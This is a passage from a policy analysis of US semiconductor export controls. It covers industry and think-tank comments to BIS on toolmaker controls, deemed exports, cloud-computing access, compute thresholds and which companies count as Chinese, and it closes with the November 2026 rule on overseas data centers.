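SIA also suggested that the end-use controls were "arguably unnecessary" now that BIS had listed the most advanced equipment. Yet its five-part remedy called for allies to copy those controls. Either dropping the controls or getting allies to adopt them would put American and foreign toolmakers on equal terms. But dropping them would let China's advanced factories gain American suppliers, while allied adoption would cut those factories off from suppliers in allied countries. SIA didn't choose between the two options, which suggests that its main concern was equal treatment.

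The tools filing repeated SIA's request that BIS license competing products at the same time. Chips are closely integrated into finished products, so customers rarely switch suppliers, and a company that gets its license first may keep the business.

SIA also wanted a wider version of the temporary general license that lets toolmakers from the United States and close allies keep using Chinese suppliers until the end of 2025. The license covers only items that BIS controls solely for anti-terrorism reasons, the least restricted items on the list. SIA asked BIS to include the newly controlled tools and related items, as the earlier company-by-company authorizations had done. It also asked for:

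- confirmation that a written document is enough to show that a Chinese supplier is working at an eligible company's direction
- a permanent exemption for upgrading machines that American and allied companies had already made, which BIS had said the general license allowed
- an exemption for laptops, phones and similar mass-market products from the control on toolmaking.

In its chip filing, SIA asked BIS to exempt controlled graphics processors used in chipmaking inspection and measurement machines, including replacement processors for equipment already installed in China.

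Toolmakers would also have had less checking to do if BIS had published the names of restricted factories. Commenters on the 2022 rule had asked for such a list, pointing out that two exporters could investigate the same factory and reach different conclusions. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Less Unintended Effects From Chip Controls, Working to Name Restricted Entities* (2024) reports that in January 2024 Mooney, a BIS official, called this request one of the "most common comments" on the 2022 controls. BIS generally also preferred to name entities but warned that no list would be complete.

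### American software used in a third country

SIA's chip filing gives an example of how far section 744.23 might reach. An American company wants to export chip design software to Company B, in a third country that is not under embargo. Company B will keep the software, use it to design chips, and send the designs to an advanced factory in China. The finished designs are outside US jurisdiction. The question is whether the American company needs a license, given that it knows all this when it exports the software.

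SIA drafted two answers and asked BIS to say which was right.

Section 744.23 controls end uses, so the license requirement depends on what the exporter knows. The exporter needs a license here because it knows that its software will contribute to chip production at an advanced Chinese factory. If it exports without one, Company B would also need a license to send the designs, because Company B would be using an item that it knew was involved in a violation.

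The regulation applies to an item "destined for" the Chinese factory. The software never goes there, either by itself or as part of the designs, so the exporter's knowledge does not matter.

BIS's answers to earlier comments support both readings. One commenter asked about an item that a company uses to make a second item, which then helps to make a third for a restricted factory. BIS replied that the license requirement reaches back to the original export if the exporter knows that "the item is ultimately destined for a prohibited end use". That favors "yes", because the commenter had described a production tool rather than a component. But another BIS answer favors "no", because it described items that arrive in their original form or inside a foreign-made product, and design software does neither.

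BIS had also said that the control does not cover a facility where only development takes place. SIA asked it to confirm that companies could send chip technology to a Chinese design house that makes no chips. If BIS agreed and also answered "yes" to the software question, an exporter might be able to supply a designer in China without a license but need one to supply a designer elsewhere, even if both sent their designs to the same Chinese factory.

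The same problem affects toolmakers. In SIA's second version of the example, the American company sends technology to a foreign company that builds chipmaking machines for an advanced Chinese factory. If the rule covers this, American suppliers need a license to help a foreign toolmaker with a sale that the toolmaker's own government permits. In its tools filing, SIA objected that this departs from the usual principle that an item's end use is its incorporation into a larger system.

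### Deemed exports

In answer to question 4, SIA and SIIA asked BIS to keep the exemption for deemed exports, which lets companies share controlled technology with foreign employees in the United States without a license.

SIA argued that a license requirement for nationals of 45 countries would discourage companies from hiring them and delay new employees from starting work, even if BIS presumed approval. It added that only the United States regulates deemed exports, so foreign competitors would not face these delays. SIA forecast that the American chip industry would be short 67,000 technicians, computer scientists and engineers by 2030, and estimated that 16,000 foreign engineers with master's degrees or doctorates leave the country each year. These figures show that the industry needs foreign engineers, but they don't include the number who come from the 45 countries.

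SIA also wanted the exemption to cover two more entries on the control list, for microprocessor technology and general computer technology. An engineer working on an exempt AI chip may also need technology from these entries, and the employer must still apply for a license to share it. SIA said some of these licenses had conditions so strict that the employee could not do the job. BIS had also asked how companies protect their technology, but SIA did not answer.

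### What BIS and its allies did next

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said its April 2024 rule corrected inadvertent errors in the two October rules and added clarifications. Those changes could not bring American controls into line with those of allies. In August 2024, Lofgren and Padilla (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, wrote that American controls were still misaligned with those of Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

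The US government was meanwhile pressing allies to do more. It wanted Germany to get the optics company Zeiss to stop shipping certain components to China, and it held talks with South Korea, which supplies spare parts for chipmaking tools. The South China Morning Post's *US calls for Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan to tighten chip curbs on China* reported that the allies were resisting.

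In September 2024, BIS added controls on several semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items and created License Exception IEC (Implemented Export Controls). Expeditors' *BIS Adds New Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) describes a framework for identifying items that the United States and its international partners control in the same way. Countries with matching controls can receive these items without individual licenses. This framework resembles the shared lists and exceptions that SIA requested, but it does not require allies to restrict servicing or unlisted equipment.

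BIS went further on December 2, 2024, when it added 140 companies to the Entity List, according to Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025). The list names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods, so the additions partly met exporters' requests that BIS name restricted buyers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that a companion rule brought more foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction through new foreign direct product rules. BIS could now restrict some foreign toolmakers without waiting for their governments to act.

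The updated US restrictions exempted key allies, but ASML's response suggests that much still depended on the Dutch government. According to Evertiq's *ASML assess the impact from updated export restrictions*, the company said its exports of immersion lithography machines to the newly listed factories could be affected if Dutch authorities reached a similar security assessment. ASML (2024) did not expect the rules to change its long-term demand forecasts, because these depend on how many wafers the world needs, not where they are made. That reasoning is less reassuring if Chinese factories keep producing wafers with Chinese machines. Asia Business Daily's *'US Export Control Emergency' Semiconductor Equipment Industry, "Government Please Take Active Role"* reported that South Korean toolmakers asked their government for more active support.

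Allies may also lack the legal means to match every American control. Allen and Goldston found gaps between American and allied legal authority to control end uses, end users and services. They judged the existing multilateral system too slow and inflexible for controls like those on China, which casts doubt on BIS's 2023 expectation that Wassenaar would eventually adopt the agency's tool controls.

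McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November that US extraterritorial controls had worked. He wanted BIS to suspend allies' exemptions until they adopted fully matching restrictions. SIA had also asked for allies to match US restrictions, but through persuasion. McGuire also warned that restricting companies by name cannot by itself keep up with China's rapid factory construction and complicated corporate structures. That is an argument for keeping the broad end-use controls that toolmakers found burdensome.

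SIA was less sure that the controls worked. In April 2025, it asked the Commerce Department for a "comprehensive evaluation" of whether the controls were protecting national security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025). BIS had said in the tools rule that it would invite public comments for its next annual report to Congress, which must cover the effect of export controls on American technological leadership.

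## Whether to control cloud access, and which companies count as Chinese

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's H100 under the chip rule could still rent one from a cloud provider outside China. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet is a service its regulations do not cover. If the customer sends data abroad, BIS treats the customer as the exporter, so the provider needs no license. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

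Question 1 was about what further rules should govern cloud providers, and question 6 was about which companies the headquarters test should cover. The answers affect each other, because a provider cannot refuse Chinese companies without knowing which companies count as Chinese.

### Three answers on cloud access

SIIA, whose members include cloud providers, urged BIS to be very cautious about controlling cloud access. It said providers have no access to their customers' workloads, customer content is encrypted, and customers usually treat their training data and methods as trade secrets. A provider ordered to describe a customer's model would have little to report, and customers might move to foreign providers to avoid the questions. SIIA wanted any reporting duty to fall on the customer. If BIS restricted providers anyway, SIIA asked it to publish an exhaustive list of the customers affected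 and to apply the same rules to foreign providers.

CSET (2024) also advised against restricting what American providers rent to Chinese companies, mainly because it thought the problem was small. It had found little public evidence that companies in China were training leading models on foreign clouds. China's Data Security Law requires a security review before a company can send "important data" abroad, and organizations doing military work would be reluctant to put their data on American machines. The chips available in China were also still fairly close in performance to those available elsewhere, though CSET expected demand for foreign cloud services to grow if that gap widened.

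CSET doubted that BIS had the legal power to control cloud access effectively. It thought the existing regulations would require BIS to use US-person controls, like those that restrict Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories. These would apply to a foreign provider only if Americans were involved in the sale, and the provider could legally take Americans off its China sales team. CSET pointed to Yotta, an Indian company that had ordered 16,000 H100s for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order another 16,000 by March 2025. Chinese customers turned away by American firms could go to such providers, or give Chinese chip designers a larger market.

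CSET also objected that the US government would lose insight into Chinese AI development if Chinese companies stopped renting cloud computing from American providers. This objection is weaker than its others, because the government learns little from such rentals unless providers report them. CSET acknowledged this by suggesting a reporting requirement as an alternative.

CSET outlined two designs for cloud controls that BIS could use separately or together if it decided to act. One would bar every user in China from using controlled AI chips on clouds outside the country. The other would bar companies on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users from renting any chip. The first would cover many more customers but fewer chips. Both depend on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider verifies who its customers are.

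Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Janet Egan, a student at Harvard, wrote *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023) in their own names. They argued that cloud rental offers an opportunity for control, because a government has little influence over a chip after its export, whereas a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time. They therefore wanted foreign developers to keep renting from American companies, but under supervision.

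Their plan would require KYC checks on customers using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It would bar American providers from supplying that much computing power to companies on the Entity List. The Commerce Department would also collect figures every six months on how much computing power providers had contracted to each region, which could reveal a sudden rise in smaller Chinese rentals.

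For the time being, Heim and Egan opposed a ban on all Chinese customers. They expected American developers to build the next generation of models first and report any dangers to the government, which could then restrict access quickly. But cutting off a customer only prevents further use of the chips, so the customer would keep any model it had already trained and copied.

### What cloud providers can see

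Heim and Egan seem to disagree with SIIA about how much a provider knows because they were mostly describing different kinds of information. SIIA (2024) told BIS in April that a provider can normally see how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. Heim and Egan's plan relies on this information. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, and Heim and Egan suggested alerts when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

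A customer using a lot of computing power may be training a large model or running a finished one for millions of users. Heim and Egan proposed using network traffic to tell the two apart. During training, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular pattern, and little traffic leaves the cluster. A finished model continually sends answers to many outside addresses and is often less busy at night. A provider could observe these patterns without reading the customer's code or data, though Heim and Egan called their work on such indicators early research.

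Billing and traffic data don't show what a model can do. CSET pointed out that a model may acquire dangerous abilities late in development, and that its developers may discover them only after extensive testing. SIIA's objection is therefore strong against a rule based on a model's capabilities, but much weaker against one based on the quantity of computing used.

Providers also need to know who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports earlier comments that providers collect no uniform set of information, although they normally require an email address and a payment method. Heim and Egan said that anyone wanting more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, because chips were scarce. A provider is therefore likely to know its largest direct customers, but it may not know who owns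 them or whether they are also renting elsewhere. Heim and Egan wanted providers to collect the names of customers' beneficial owners, and to use a cryptographic technique that would reveal only when a customer near the threshold was also a heavy user of another provider.

BIS proposed its own KYC rule on January 29, 2024, twelve days after comments on the chip rule closed. American providers would have had to verify the identities of all their foreign customers, ensure that foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal relied on two executive orders and emergency economic powers, so BIS did not need to treat cloud rental as an export.

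SIIA argued that the proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which limits when providers may disclose customer records without legal process. It also thought determined attackers would use false identities or foreign providers. SIIA estimated a cost of $2.5 billion a year by assuming that the cloud industry would spend the same share of its revenue on KYC as American banks do. Banks check far more customers than Heim and Egan's plan would have covered, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of checking only the largest users.

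President Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require the reports on AI training. In November 2026, BIS used export controls on the chips to restrict cloud access.

### Whether a compute threshold lasts

Heim and Egan supported a starting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations because it excluded every existing model but would capture the next generation of large ones. They calculated that a training run of that size would need at least 48,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and would cost at least $350 million. They expected more developers to cross the threshold over time as training runs kept growing.

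CSET agreed that computing power was probably the best available way to identify large models, but it warned that developers have strong incentives to reduce how much they need. A threshold that is too high could miss smaller models with dangerous abilities, while one that is too low would flag more models than officials could easily review.

Heim and Egan had asked the government to keep updating the threshold, and their regional figures might have shown growth below it. But if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the government would have to lower the threshold. That would bring in more customers and weaken Heim and Egan's argument that only a few very large companies would bear the cost.

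### Which companies count as Chinese

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) did not answer question 1. On question 6, it called the extension of controls to companies headquartered in countries of concern "unprecedented" and wanted a test that exporters could apply easily. SIA proposed counting a company as Chinese if it was organized under Chinese law. SIIA proposed a test based on majority ownership by a company headquartered in a D:5 country, with guidance on how to treat holding companies.

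A company can count as Chinese under one of these definitions but not another. For example, an imaginary cloud company might be registered and headquartered in Singapore, with Japanese investors owning part of it and a parent company run from Shenzhen owning the rest. The table shows whether an exporter would need a license under the headquarters test to sell controlled chips to this company.

| Who owns the Singapore company | 2023 wording: headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | SIA: place of incorporation | SIIA: majority ownership |
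|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen company registered in China, 55% | Yes | Yes, if the test also applies to the parent | Yes |
| Shenzhen company registered in the Cayman Islands, 55% | Probably yes | No | Yes, if BIS looks at where the owner is run |
| The same Cayman company, 45%, with the right to appoint most directors | Unclear | No | No |

The arrangement in the second row is common. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, both have parent companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Under SIA's definition, the headquarters test might not require a license to sell H100s to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany, which is the kind of sale the test was meant to control. SIA's definition is the easiest to apply, but it would exempt some of the companies BIS was most worried about.

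SIIA's definition handles that case better. It is weaker in the third row, where a Chinese company could reduce its stake to just under half and keep control. A test based on control would cover this, but exporters would need to know about voting rights and board appointments, which private companies often do not publish. SIA anticipated this difficulty and asked BIS for specific criteria if the agency chose to consider control.

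SIA also asked whether exporters needed a certificate from every customer or could rely on the customer's website, how often they had to check again, and whether BIS would be lenient about honest mistakes. These questions matter under any of the definitions because a company can move its headquarters or change owners after a sale.

In September 2025, BIS adopted an ownership percentage for a different purpose. Its Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to firms that those companies own by 50 percent or more. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. Even in force, the Affiliates Rule would not settle question 6, because the rule depends on whether the owner is listed, not where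 the owner is based. The suspension does limit CSET's second design and Heim and Egan's ban, which both relied on lists, because a listed company could try to rent cloud access through a subsidiary that BIS has not listed.

### Whether the headquarters test closed the main route

CSET argued against cloud controls partly because it thought the headquarters test already stopped Chinese cloud companies from getting restricted chips for their own data centers abroad. It considered this the most worrying route to the chips, because Chinese customers would trust those companies with their data and Chinese regulators might be more relaxed about the transfer.

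It may have reopened in May 2025, when some companies took BIS's decision not to enforce the AI diffusion rule as a wider relaxation. In May 2026 guidance, BIS said that sales to companies headquartered in China still required a license, wherever the recipient was located. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the non-enforcement policy had never covered the older headquarters requirement. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the intervening year, and that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using them. A commentator quoted by Asia Times thought BIS might have mistakenly allowed Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. None of this proves that many chips reached Chinese companies, but it shows that CSET's argument depended on consistent enforcement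 as well as a well-written test.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap in its export rules for rented computing power with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced AI chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. If a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator may also need a license.

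CSET had assumed that BIS would have to regulate the people providing the service. BIS instead attached the condition to the chips, which remain under US jurisdiction after export. A provider like Yotta cannot avoid the rule by keeping Americans out of its sales team, because it still needs American chips. This removes much of CSET's concern that foreign providers would take over the business. But it may increase the other risk CSET identified, that Chinese developers with fewer places to rent would buy more Chinese chips.

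The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. According to Wiley, the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but doesn't entirely overturn it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data center deals "significant but contestable". Data centers already serving these customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

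The limit is 12,000,000 TPP, counted at one data center or across several that are linked to work as a unit. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. On Heim and Egan's assumptions, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule therefore applies to much smaller rentals than those Heim and Egan wanted providers to check. Better training methods could also make this limit less effective, by letting developers train more capable models on the same 760 chips, but the limit is far lower to begin with. Chinese companies might also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. Both CSET and Heim and Egan had warned that customers could split their work this way.

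SIIA got part of what it asked for, since the rule covers foreign cloud providers and elsewhere gives American ones an advantage. BIS now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts shipments to companies with an American headquarters or parent company if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also describes the data center restrictions as applying overseas, so a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States appears to fall outside them.

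BIS did not give SIIA a complete list of barred customers. Data centers, foundries and chip exporters must investigate their customers themselves, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. The license requirement still uses the 2023 wording about headquarters and ultimate parents, so BIS adopted neither incorporation nor majority ownership as the test. In the table's third example, the exporter would have to investigate the 45 percent stake and decide whether its holder is the ultimate parent.

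To apply the main limit, a provider must know where a customer is headquartered and how much computing power it supplies to that customer. Both are easier to establish than what a model can do. But BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users. To rely on this exemption, a provider must know what the customer is running, which SIIA had said providers generally cannot see. The customer's line of business does not show whether the exemption applies, because online retailers and social media companies may also develop general-purpose AI models.

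It is uncertain how much the 2024 comments influenced any of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies address the 12,000,000 limit and the method of adding up linked data centers.
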